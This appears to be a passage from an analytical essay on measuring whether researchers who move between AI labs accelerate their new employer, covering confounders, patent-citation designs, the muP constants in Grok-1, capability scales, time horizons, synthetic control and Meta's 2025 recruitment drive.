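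The same mistake is possible at OpenAI. If one of its models uses Muon, people may credit Jordan's arrival, although OpenAI could have learned the method from his post, as Moonshot did. His contribution would be whatever he added beyond the public version. He might have spared OpenAI some of the work that Moonshot had to do before the method was stable in a very large model. An investigator would measure that by comparing how long labs with and without such a recruit took to get from the public description to a working large-scale version.

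### Other changes in the same months

A lab that can afford famous researchers can usually afford more chips too. Meta, for example, was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers in the year it recruited from OpenAI. Even a small increase in computing power biases the estimate of the hires' effect upward. Training a model with 30% more computation helps about as much as making training 1.3 times as efficient, and outsiders rarely know a lab's training computation that precisely. They would need to compare models trained with the same amount of computation before and after the hire. If the later model is no better, the lab's improvement came from its chips.

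Companies also tend to reorganise when they hire. Meta put its recruits into a new group, so outsiders can't separate the effect of what they knew from the effects of the group's structure and priority within the company. Reorganisation can speed up work by ending duplication, or slow it down for months while people settle into new teams, which hides part of a hire's contribution. Teams that were reorganised without receiving any recruits make the best comparison. For example, Google merged its two main AI groups in April 2023, and such a merger can change a lab's pace without any new hires.

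A lab can also learn from a rival's model without hiring anyone who built it. In distillation, developers collect a strong model's answers and train their own model to imitate them. This can transfer abilities quickly, and if it coincides with a hire, the gains can be mistaken for the recruit's work. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek denied deliberately using OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pre-training, but acknowledged that its web data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

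Distillation often leaves traces in the imitating model, which may share the other model's odd phrasings and characteristic errors, or even give the other model's name when asked who made it. A recruit's knowledge of training methods would not normally cause these similarities. It would more likely produce better results on new kinds of problems, including some where the old employer's model does badly.

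Knowledge can also pass between labs through data suppliers. Labs pay outside companies to write problems, grade answers and build practice environments for reinforcement learning, and the larger suppliers have served several labs at once. A supplier that learns from one customer which tasks work well can offer similar tasks to the next. When Meta bought 49% of the supplier Scale AI in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved to cut back their work with it. If a supplier is responsible for an improvement, its customers should improve on the same narrow kinds of task at about the same time, whether or not they hired anyone.

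Axios describes frontier AI as a tightly connected ecosystem in which rival companies invest in one another and use the same cloud providers. Researchers at different labs also share houses, go to the same conferences and stay friends with former colleagues. A recruit who brings a method adds little if the lab would have heard about it through these contacts anyway. But the same contacts can also make an analyst underestimate a recruit's effect. A recruit who keeps in touch with friends at a third lab may speed up that lab too, which shrinks the measured difference if the analyst uses that lab for comparison.

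An employer can learn something useful from interviewing a candidate who never takes the job. According to Axios, Apple has sued OpenAI, alleging that it used internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires. A new project that starts between an interview and the candidate's first day, or after the candidate turns down the offer, would be evidence that the interview passed on information.

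### Researchers join labs that are already rising

Reverse causation means that the supposed effect is really the cause. A lab may attract researchers because it is doing well, rather than do well because it attracted them. The flow of engineers from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2025 may be an example. There is a financial motive too. Axios reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies go public, and shares are most attractive in a company whose prospects are improving. (The same expectations raise company valuations, so a valuation that rises after a hire is weak evidence as well.)

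This bias overstates the effect of a hire, and the usual check for it may fail. An event study looks for improvement before the hire, but outsiders can only see models that a lab has released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If a researcher had heard how good the model was and joined in January 2023, the public record would show no improvement before the hire and a large improvement two months after it, even though that improvement had helped to attract the researcher. To rule this out, an investigator would need to know when the lab finished training each model and what recruits had heard about it before they accepted.

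Labs also hire when they are in trouble, which can bias a before-and-after comparison in either direction. Meta's recruitment drive in June 2025 came two months after the disappointing reception of its Llama 4 models. Suppose a lab's models normally gain 6 points on some scale every half-year, but one bad decision limits the gain to 2. The lab hires several stars, and in the next half-year the gain is 6 again. The stars appear to have added 4 points, even if the lab merely returned to normal. If the lab was instead in a lasting decline, the comparison understates their effect, because the next gain might have been zero without them. Data from several earlier releases would help distinguish a single bad result from a decline, but most frontier labs have made few major releases under the same leadership.

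### What the adoption of a method proves

These explanations can be weighed against a hire's effect with a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of an observation if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if another is true. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab has a recruit who knows a certain method. Within nine months, 80% of labs with such a recruit adopt the method, and so do 60% of labs without one. These percentages are invented, but a high figure for labs without a recruit is realistic for an idea that everyone can see is important. The observer then learns that the lab has adopted the method. The likelihood ratio is

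0.80 / 0.60 ≈ 1.33,

so even odds become 1.33 to 1, which is a probability of about 57%. The adoption has told the observer very little.

A lab known to have such a recruit may still have adopted the method for another reason. Of every 100 labs with a recruit, 80 adopt the method within nine months. If labs with and without a recruit are otherwise alike, about 60 of those 80 would have adopted it by then anyway, so only about 20, or 25%, needed the recruit to adopt it in that time. Some of the other 60 may have adopted it sooner because of the recruit, but checking only whether a lab had adopted the method by nine months wouldn't show that.

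Nobody knows these percentages, and there are few labs from which to estimate them. If three of five labs without a relevant hire adopted the method, the true adoption rate for such labs could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If the other figure stays at 80%, the updated probability could be anywhere from 46% to 84%.

More specific observations are stronger evidence. If 30% of labs with a recruit adopt the method within two months, compared with 5% of labs without one, an adoption that fast raises the probability that a lab has a recruit from 50% to about 86%. Unusual details can be even stronger evidence, because independent teams often find the same big idea but seldom make all the same small choices. If 20% of labs with a recruit use an arbitrary setting that the old employer never published, compared with 1% of labs without a recruit, a match raises the probability from 50%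 to about 95%. If the old employer had already published the setting, any lab could have copied it, and a match would be hardly any evidence of a recruit.

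## Papers, patents and released code as evidence

Outsiders comparing two labs' methods have to rely on what the labs make public, which is mostly papers, patents and, for some models, code and weights. These records can sometimes show that a recruit's ideas reached the new employer, but they are much weaker evidence that the employer made progress sooner as a result.

### Tracing ideas through patents

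The best design for tracing a recruit's ideas comes from research on inventors in general, not on AI. In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2011) asked whether companies use an inventor's earlier patents more after hiring that inventor. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so the new employer's citations to the recruit's earlier patents roughly measure how often it uses the recruit's ideas. After the move, these citations rose by about 219% on average, roughly tripling.

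The estimate comes from a difference-in-differences comparison. In their 2010 draft, which put the estimate at 202%, Singh and Agrawal started with 3,976 patents from the 1980s whose inventors later changed companies. They paired each with a control patent from the same year and technology class, whose inventor worked at another company and did not move. They then counted how often the recruit's new employer cited each patent before and after the move.

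Companies were already citing the patents of people they would later hire at a rate of 1.4 citations a year per 100 patents, compared with 0.5 for control patents. Companies evidently hire people whose work they already follow. After the move, the rates were 4.0 and 0.6, but comparing only those rates would credit the hires with a difference that partly existed beforehand. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves an increase of about 2.5 citations. A fuller calculation that adjusts for each patent's age and quality gives an increase of 2.8, or 202% of the original 1.4.

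A company might also enter a new field and hire someone from that field as part of the same plan. Singh and Agrawal found a hint of this, since citations to the recruits' patents had begun to rise slightly in the two years before the move. When they matched the patents again, this time also on earlier citations and the inventor's experience, the early rise disappeared and the jump after the move remained. But they found no match for more than a third of the recruits' patents, and these tended to be the most cited. An AI study would have the same trouble with the researchers people argue about most, such as Noam Shazeer, because they have no close match. Singh and Agrawal prefer to write that hiring "facilitates" the use of ideas, not that it causes it.

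In the more closely matched sample, 46% of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier work in new patents. Another 22% came from patents by their past or present collaborators, and 32% from those by everyone else at the company. Singh and Agrawal expected the recruit's share to shrink quickly as colleagues learned the ideas, but recruits were still responsible for more than a third of the citations eight years after they arrived. If AI labs are similar, much of what a recruit brings stays with the recruit, and the lab could lose it when that person leaves.

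Most of these patents were already public when their inventors moved, yet the new employers used them far more after the inventors joined. This suggests that an inventor can still be worth hiring after their method has been published, as Muon was.

None of this evidence measures speed. A citation shows that a later invention drew on an earlier one, but not when the company would otherwise have made the later one. If a recruit continues an old project at the new company, and it displaces equally good work the company had planned, citations to the recruit's patents would rise even though the company had not sped up. A recruit who persuades new colleagues to drop a failing project may save them months without generating any citations.

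The design is also of little use for judging one hire. At the rates in the 2010 draft, a company that hired an inventor with ten earlier patents would make about 0.8 citations to those patents in two years, compared with about 0.3 if it had not hired the inventor. If citations arrive independently, the chance of at least one is about 55% with the hire and 26% without it. The company could therefore easily make no citations even if hiring the inventor had nearly tripled its use of the inventor's ideas.

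### What an AI version would need

An AI version could use papers instead of patents. It would need four things, all hard to get: a dated list of moves between labs, the recruits' earlier papers, similar papers by researchers who didn't move, and several years of documents in which the new employer cites its sources.

Even the date of a researcher's move is hard to determine. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) inferred moves from the employers that researchers list on their papers. A change of employer can show up only if an author has at least two papers, and only 294,000 of the nearly 1.2 million authors in their data did. A researcher who stops publishing after joining a lab never appears to have moved.

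*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by linking papers to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. It compared people who left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 with people who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry were writing about 65% fewer papers a year relative to the comparison group.

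Patents make up for only some of the loss. The number of patents per researcher rose by 530%, but from a low level, and the chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by just 6 percentage points. Patent applications also appear late, because the US patent office normally publishes them 18 months after filing. One that Meta filed when its new recruits arrived in June 2025 would become public around December 2026. A lab that wants to keep a method secret will not file, because a patent has to describe the invention.

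Akcigit and colleagues studied moves out of universities, so their figures don't show how publishing changes when someone goes from OpenAI to Anthropic. The change is probably smaller, because such a person has usually already stopped publishing much. This doesn't make the analyst's work easier, since there are few papers from before the move to trace and few later papers that might draw on them.

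The choice of control papers matters too. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, found that AI papers with a company author receive significantly more citations than purely academic ones. An analyst who compared a recruit's papers from Google with university papers could therefore mistake the general prominence of company research for an effect of the move. The age of the papers also matters, because citations build up slowly. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers who entered industry first gained citations relative to similar colleagues who stayed in universities, then lost ground as they spent longer in industry. The same move could appear to raise or lower a researcher's influence, depending on when the analyst stopped counting.

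Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on some sensitive papers can delay a researcher's last DeepMind paper until after they have moved to a new employer. All of the new employer's citations to that paper then come after the hire, because there was nothing to cite before. Control papers would therefore have to come from labs with similar embargoes. The delay is also long compared with the likely effect. A method worth 1.8 months of progress could help a rival and become common knowledge among labs before the paper about it appears.

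Labs have also become less willing to describe their models. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score AI companies on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from changes in the questions and companies covered, but low scores are a problem for this kind of study either way, because outsiders can't count whose ideas a lab used if it says nothing about how it trained a model.

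### Names on papers

Some model reports list the people who worked on the model. An outsider can use these lists to confirm that a recruit was involved, which can't be assumed even for prominent researchers. Barret Zoph, for example, changed labs and ended up in sales. Outsiders can also estimate how much of a team is new by comparing the lists for successive models. DeepSeek's paper on R1 marks the contributors who had since left.

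A name on an author list doesn't show what that person changed. OpenAI's GPT-4 report is unusually specific, and credits Jakub Pachocki as overall lead and optimization lead for pre-training. Even this doesn't show which decisions he made or how the model would have turned out under someone else. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 authors. Their order doesn't show how much each person contributed, because the initials of the first few dozen spell a sentence about how fast the model thinks.

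Shorter author lists have oddities too. In *Tensor Programs V*, a paper on tuning large models, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) note that they put the two lead authors in random order. The conference version names ten authors, while Microsoft's web page for the paper names nine, some in a different order. An analyst who relied on the web page would miss Nick Ryder of OpenAI.

Mark Zuckerberg used the author lists of research papers to find people to recruit, which gives labs a reason to publish fewer names. A recruit's absence from an author list is therefore weak evidence that the recruit contributed nothing.

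### What released models reveal

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, so public code holds no evidence of most of the prominent researcher moves since 2023. Other labs release some models. In March 2024, for example, xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, released the weights and architecture of Grok-1, which has 314 billion parameters. Grok-1 had finished pre-training in October 2023, according to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024).

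Anyone who runs a released model needs its exact dimensions, so they are easy to find. *Convert grok-1 weight to torch*, a short script by a programmer called teleprint-me, lists 64 layers, each with eight "experts", or alternative sub-networks. The model uses two of the eight for each fragment of text. The script also lists several fixed multipliers that the model applies to its internal numbers. A lab may never explain why it chose these multipliers, so they are a good place to look for a recruit's habits.

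A model doesn't need its optimizer settings, such as how far each training step moves the weights, once training is over. Outsiders therefore learn them only if the lab publishes its training code or describes them in a report, as DeepSeek did for V3. Sometimes the weights do hint at which optimizer the lab used. Moonshot found that Muon spreads information more evenly across the directions of a weight table than AdamW does, and an outsider could look for the same pattern in another lab's model.

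Training data, failed runs and the recipe for post-training remain hidden. xAI released Grok-1 as it stood after pre-training, with no fine-tuning for conversation or any other use. The public code may not be what xAI used itself. In the notes to the *Grok-1* code release, xAI warns that the code runs the model's mixture-of-experts layers inefficiently, and explains that it chose a simple version so that users could check that the model works without special low-level code. Fast code for thousands of chips is one of the main things an experienced engineer can bring to a new employer, and this release would not show it.

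### The constants in Grok-1

Grok-1 is a good test of how much one can learn from such details, because xAI co-founder Greg Yang had previously helped develop a distinctive method at Microsoft called maximal update parametrization, or muP. *Tensor Programs V* describes the method.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, has to be about right, and the best value usually changes with a model's width, meaning roughly how many numbers each layer uses to represent a fragment of text. When Yang and colleagues widened a small network from 256 to 8,192 in one experiment, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten. muP is a set of rules for changing the starting weights, learning rates and certain multipliers as a model gets wider, so that the best settings stay nearly the same. A lab can then tune a small model, which takes less compute, and copy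 the settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues copied settings from a model with 40 million weights to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for the version of GPT-3 of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the pre-training.

Three of Grok-1's multipliers could come from muP. One of them multiplies the numbers that represent the input text by 78.38, the square root of the model's width of 6,144. One version of muP uses this multiplier, but so did the original transformer paper in 2017, so its presence in Grok-1 isn't evidence either way.

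The multiplier in the attention step, where the model weighs the relevance of different parts of the text, is 0.0884. This matches the usual transformer rule of one over the square root of the size of each attention unit, which is 128 here. muP instead makes the multiplier inversely proportional to that size, but labs that use muP often add a constant so that the two rules agree at a chosen size. If xAI chose 128, muP would also give 0.0884.

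The multiplier on the model's output is more informative. It is 0.577, which has no obvious explanation in an ordinary transformer. In one version of muP, the output multiplier falls with the square root of the width, and users can measure the width relative to a smaller base model. If xAI's base width was 2,048, the rule gives

1 / √(6,144 / 2,048) = 1 / √3 ≈ 0.577.

That isn't convincing by itself, because 2,048 is a guess that makes the formula fit. But in 2025 xAI also released Grok-2, which is 8,192 wide. With the same base width, the rule gives

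1 / √(8,192 / 2,048) = 1 / √4 = 0.5,

and 0.5 is indeed Grok-2's output multiplier. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has the same three values for Grok-1 as the conversion script, so a copying error in the script is unlikely.

xAI therefore probably used muP or something very close to it. The constants can't settle the question completely, since muP's most important rules concern learning rates, which the release leaves out. The evidence was also easy to remove. Yang and colleagues point out that once training is over, a lab can fold such multipliers into the weights. Had xAI done so, the model would have behaved in the same way and the 0.577 would have vanished. An outsider who finds no such constant in another lab's model can't conclude that the lab didn't use muP.

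This may look like a case of know-how moving with people. Yang was one link, and Igor Babuschkin, who worked at OpenAI when he co-wrote the paper, was also a founder of xAI. xAI introduced its team in July 2023 and finished pre-training Grok-1 about three months later.

But xAI could have used muP without hiring its inventors, because the method was already public. The paper appeared in March 2022, 19 months before xAI finished pre-training Grok-1, with a free software package for applying the method. Microsoft's *µTransfer*, a post for a wider audience, explained the method and credited OpenAI researchers with helping to test it. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, used muP in models it released in March 2023 without employing Yang or Babuschkin. Four of the paper's other co-authors were on OpenAI's GPT-4 pre-training team, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report lists the paper in its references.

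Yang may still have saved xAI time. Chickering (2025), in *The Spectral Maximal Update Parameterization in Theory and Practice*, estimates that implementing muP correctly could save millions of dollars on a large training run. Someone who helped invent the method is more likely to implement it correctly on the first attempt, but the constants would look the same if xAI had worked from the paper and the software alone. There is also no xAI model made without Yang to compare with Grok-1, because he was there from the start.

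### How specific a match has to be

The more specific the similarity between two labs' methods, the less likely it is that the second lab developed its method independently. A shared general idea is the weakest evidence against independent discovery. The same unusual choice about how to carry out the idea is stronger evidence, and a shared arbitrary constant or error is the strongest.

A shared general idea is weak evidence because people working on the same problem tend to reach it independently. Every lab that trains large models wants to avoid tuning them at full size, so several labs will try to tune small models and transfer the result. The same pressures led DeepSeek and Moonshot to build similar reasoning models.

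An unusual choice is better evidence of a transfer, because an independent team might well have solved the problem another way. But publication can make an unusual choice common. Grok-1 limits the size of certain numbers in its attention step with a smooth cap, which most language models at the time did not use. Google's Gemma 2, released three months after Grok-1, used the same kind of cap. Several of xAI's founders had worked at Google, but the shared technique is weak evidence of a transfer in either direction, because it had been in print since 2016 and the two models set the cap differently, at 30 in Grok-1 and 50 in Gemma 2. A lab that simply copied the other would probably have copied the number too, although it might have adjusted it later.

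A match on an arbitrary constant is stronger evidence because the problem gives no reason to choose that value. Suppose ten values of a setting work equally well. A team that picks one at random has a 10% chance of matching the old employer's value, and a 0.1% chance of matching three such settings. Real teams don't pick at random, though. They like round numbers and often keep the default settings of popular software. If half of all teams keep the defaults, and the old employer did too, the chance of matching all three settings is about 50%, because a team that keeps one default tends to keep the others. Similarly, if OpenAI turned out to have privately used xAI's apparent base width of 2,048, the match would mean little, because engineers favour powers of two and only a handful of them would be sensible here.

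A shared error can be the strongest evidence of copying, because otherwise two teams would have to make the same mistake independently. Copied bugs matter in court for the same reason. Here too, an investigator has to rule out a common public source. In October 2024, developers found that several popular training libraries averaged a model's errors incorrectly when they processed a batch of examples in parts. Two labs with that bug may have got it from a public library rather than from each other.

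The details that best prove a transfer often save the new employer the least time. An arbitrary constant is revealing because many other values would have worked as well, which also means the employer lost little by not knowing it. If only one value worked, finding it might take weeks of experiments, and a recruit who remembered it would help a lot. But other labs that ran the experiments would arrive at the same value, so a match would no longer suggest that the recruit had supplied it.

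A group of matching details can still be evidence of a larger transfer. If a lab's new training system shares a dozen unpublished settings with a rival's, a researcher hired from that rival probably brought much of the design too, which could have taken months to develop. An investigator would then have to estimate how long the lab would have needed to build an equally good system itself, which can't be worked out from any number of matching settings.

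## Release dates and test scores as evidence

Matching settings can show that a method moved between labs, but not how much time the lab saved. Release dates can help measure that, and outsiders can look them up along with each model's test scores. If a recruit sped up a lab by three months, the lab's next model should come out about three months earlier than it otherwise would have, or be correspondingly better on the same date. To detect this, an analyst needs a measure of ability that is comparable across models and years, and an estimate of how the lab would have done without the recruit.

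### Putting different models on one scale

A single benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, is of little use over several years. The best models soon answer nearly everything correctly, and labs move on to harder tests. Ho and colleagues got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model has one level of ability, C, that each benchmark has one difficulty, D, and that

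score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the researchers could find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once, and then compare models that had no test in common. On their scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

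A single score for overall ability doesn't show which tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. Claude models do better on a test of software engineering than their overall scores would predict, and worse on a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models show the reverse. A lab that shifts its effort toward coding may therefore seem to slow down if the overall score includes many image tests.

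METR, an independent evaluator, measures models' ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model succeeds at on half of its attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

Hours are easier to picture than points on an abstract scale, but equal multiples of an hour are not equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A lab whose models went from 3 minutes to 30 just after a hire would therefore seem to have sped up.

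The horizons are also uncertain because METR has to estimate how long people take on each task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different ways of handling this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is over four months of progress. An error that affects every lab's models equally does not change the gaps between them, so comparisons between labs are more reliable than one lab's horizon alone.

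For a study of hires, the most useful outcome is a lab's lag, which is how long after the leader it reaches a given level. Unlike a raw score, the lag doesn't change merely because the whole field has advanced. The abilities that Ho and colleagues list, combined with release dates, give a rough history for Anthropic:

| Anthropic model | Released | Ability | First listed rival at that level | Lag |
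|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | none | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 1.97 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 1 month |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 2.22 | o1, December 2024 | 2–3 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.26 | o1, December 2024 | 5–6 months |

After John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, Anthropic's lag grew from zero to more than five months. This does not show that he slowed Anthropic down, because OpenAI had released the first reasoning models and its rivals needed time to catch up.

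The last row also shows how sensitive a lag is to small differences in score. If Claude Opus 4 had scored 2.30 instead of 2.26, it would have beaten every listed rival released before April 2025, and its lag would have been about one month. The uncertainty in scores is often large enough to affect the lag. For example, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its own rescaled version of the index, with a plausible range from 151.5 to 158.4.

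In late 2025 the ten best models scored within about 0.2 points of one another on the scale that Ho and colleagues built. The frontier usually advances 0.55 points a year, so 0.2 points is a little over four months of progress. A recruit who put a lab 1.8 months ahead would raise its score by about 0.08 points, which is enough to change its rank but hard to distinguish from an ordinary difference between two tests.

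### Separating computing power from efficiency

Ho and colleagues separated the effect of extra compute from that of better methods with the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, Meta had trained models of several sizes with the same recipe, so any difference in ability should come from compute. On average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, which is where their sixfold yearly gain in efficiency comes from.

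In principle, an analyst could calculate b for a lab's models before and after a hire and see whether it rose unusually fast. That requires knowing F. If outsiders overestimate a lab's compute by a factor of three, they will underestimate b by 0.168 × ln(3), or about 0.18, which is equivalent to seven and a half months of ordinary progress in methods. The error cancels if it applies equally to the models before and after the hire. If it applies only to the later models, it hides that much real improvement.

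Errors like this do happen. In March 2025, Willison (2025) reproduced a note from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet should not be counted among models trained with 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

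Outside analysts who relied on those estimates would therefore have credited chips with some of the progress that came from Anthropic's methods. Those methods would include any brought by the many researchers who joined Anthropic from OpenAI and Google DeepMind in these years.

Nobody can redo the calculation from Kaplan's statement, because it gives an upper limit for most models rather than a figure for each. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have exceeded the limit. The other labs have made no similar correction. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that labs usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, but it can't see their data either.

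Even accurate totals would leave a problem, because some kinds of training produce much more ability per operation than others. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after pre-training. Their ability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that reinforcement learning for o1 probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Labs then increased reinforcement learning about tenfold every three to five months. A lab that only did more reinforcement learning would appear to have found much better methods, because the value of k that Ho and colleagues used comes from models trained without it.

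Some methods, such as the transformer, also help more in larger training runs, so a lab that buys more chips can gain more from a method it already had. An analyst using the equation would count that gain as better know-how and might credit it to a recent recruit.

Labs could help by publishing their pretraining loss. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's record back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning, so it would be a good way to look for the effect of a recruit who works on pretraining, but it would miss a reinforcement-learning expert's contribution entirely. Labs that measure loss on different text also can't compare their curves directly.

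### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a lab that merely keeps pace with the field improves by a factor of

2^(9/3.6) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

in the nine months after any hire. It would improve just as much in nine months without one. If the recruit is worth 1.8 months, the lab makes 10.8 months of progress in nine, and its horizon grows by a factor of 8. An observer who compares the old model with the new one sees the eightfold improvement, but the recruit is responsible only for the difference between 5.7 and 8, a factor of 1.4.

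Analysts can instead look for a change in the lab's pace. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data and found that they could usually detect a doubling of the frontier's pace within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If that rate applied independently to each of six labs, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.62⁶, or about 94%.

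A doubling is also much more than most hires could plausibly achieve. Doubling a lab's pace for nine months would put it nine months ahead, while a 20% acceleration would put it 1.8 months ahead. Individual labs release few models, so their trends are hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that one of its measures had little power to detect a change even for the whole field, because it covered only about a year before reasoning models.

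Even when a lab's pace clearly changes, the cause can be uncertain. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write its code. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up because of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

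Recruits could also explain Anthropic's speedup. Engineers were leaving OpenAI for Anthropic in large numbers in 2025, and some of them probably knew how OpenAI trained its reasoning models. All three explanations predict that Anthropic would speed up around late 2025, so its release dates can't distinguish between them.

AI's contribution to research is becoming harder to ignore when estimating a recent hire's effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more access than any outsider studying hires has had, but METR and Anthropic's researchers were still significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could speed up other developers. Anyone estimating a hire's effect would have to subtract AI's contribution first, with less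 information than METR had.

### Synthetic control with six labs

A simple comparison needs another lab that would have developed as the hiring lab would have without the hire, and there may be no such lab. With synthetic control, an analyst instead compares the hiring lab with a weighted average of several unaffected labs, choosing the weights so that the average matches the hiring lab's record before the hire.

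For example, a lab gains 10 points in one half-year and 14 in the next, then makes a hire. Lab B gains 8 and 12 points in those half-years, and Lab C gains 14 and 18. A weighted average of two-thirds B and one-third C matches the hiring lab's gains of 10 and 14. In the half-year after the hire, B gains 17 points and C gains 26, so the same weighted average is 20. If the hiring lab gains 23, the estimated effect of the hire is 3 points.

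To find out whether 3 points is unusual, the analyst runs a placebo test. The analyst pretends that each of the other labs made the hire instead, builds a mix for it from the remaining labs, and records the gap. Gaps of 3 points among labs that hired nobody would suggest that the original gap was due to chance. The p-value is the share of all the labs, including the hiring lab, whose gap is at least as large as the hiring lab's.

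With six labs in total, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, while researchers usually require 0.05 or less. If the hiring lab's gap is the largest, the p-value is 1/6 no matter how large that gap is. Reaching 0.05 would require at least 20 labs. When economists used the method to study California's 1988 tobacco law, they compared the state with 38 others, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/39, or about 0.026.

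Pooling several hires could help in theory. If two labs made unrelated hires in different years and each came first in its own test, the probability of both results arising by chance would be 1/36, below the threshold. But frontier labs hire from one another so often that the tests would not be independent, and hardly any unaffected labs would be left for comparison.

If a lab scores below all the others, no average of their scores can match its own. The analyst could match its rate of improvement instead. That assumes a lab far behind improves in the same way as the leaders, but it can often catch up quickly by adopting methods that others have published.

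### Which dates to use

All these methods require a hire date, and several dates are plausible. Reporters usually give the date the move became public, but the researcher may start months later because of garden leave, which is paid time off before joining a rival. Google DeepMind's noncompete clauses reportedly work this way.

The recruit's work then takes time to reach a product. If a company announces a hire on July 1 and the researcher has six months of garden leave, the job starts in January. The researcher might spend two months learning the new systems before a three-month pre-training run begins in March. Two months of post-training and testing would put the release in August, 13 months after the announcement. A post-training expert who could start immediately might improve a model due out within weeks. An analyst who assumed the same delay for both would look for at least one effect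 at the wrong time.

Labs also choose when to release a model, and they may delay a disappointing one or rush out a good one to compete with a rival. Meta previewed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, in April 2025 and then postponed its release. Some models reach selected customers before anyone else can use them, so it is unclear which date to treat as the release date.

A change in release policy can look like faster research. A lab that releases one model a year may have reached that model's level internally many months earlier, whereas monthly releases roughly track a lab's internal progress. If a new research chief switches from yearly to monthly releases, the lab's measured lag will usually shrink even if its research goes no faster.

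With so many possible dates, analysts could choose, perhaps unconsciously, the one that makes the hire look best. They should therefore choose the date and the expected delay before looking at any scores.

### Meta's recruitment drive as a test

Meta's hiring in the summer of 2025 is the best public case for trying these methods. It was large and fairly sudden, and Meta's models before and after it were very different.

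Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025. Many developers found them disappointing, and Meta drew criticism for entering a specially tuned version in a popular ranking of chatbots. Two months later, Meta bought a stake in Scale AI for about $14 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to lead Meta's AI work. The researchers from OpenAI arrived that summer. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI groups but none from its newest team.

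Two of Meta's new recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI within weeks, and Yann LeCun, Meta's long-serving chief AI scientist, announced in November that he was leaving. Meta's capital spending also rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025. An analyst can date the hiring to within a few weeks but can't separate its effect from that of everything else that changed.

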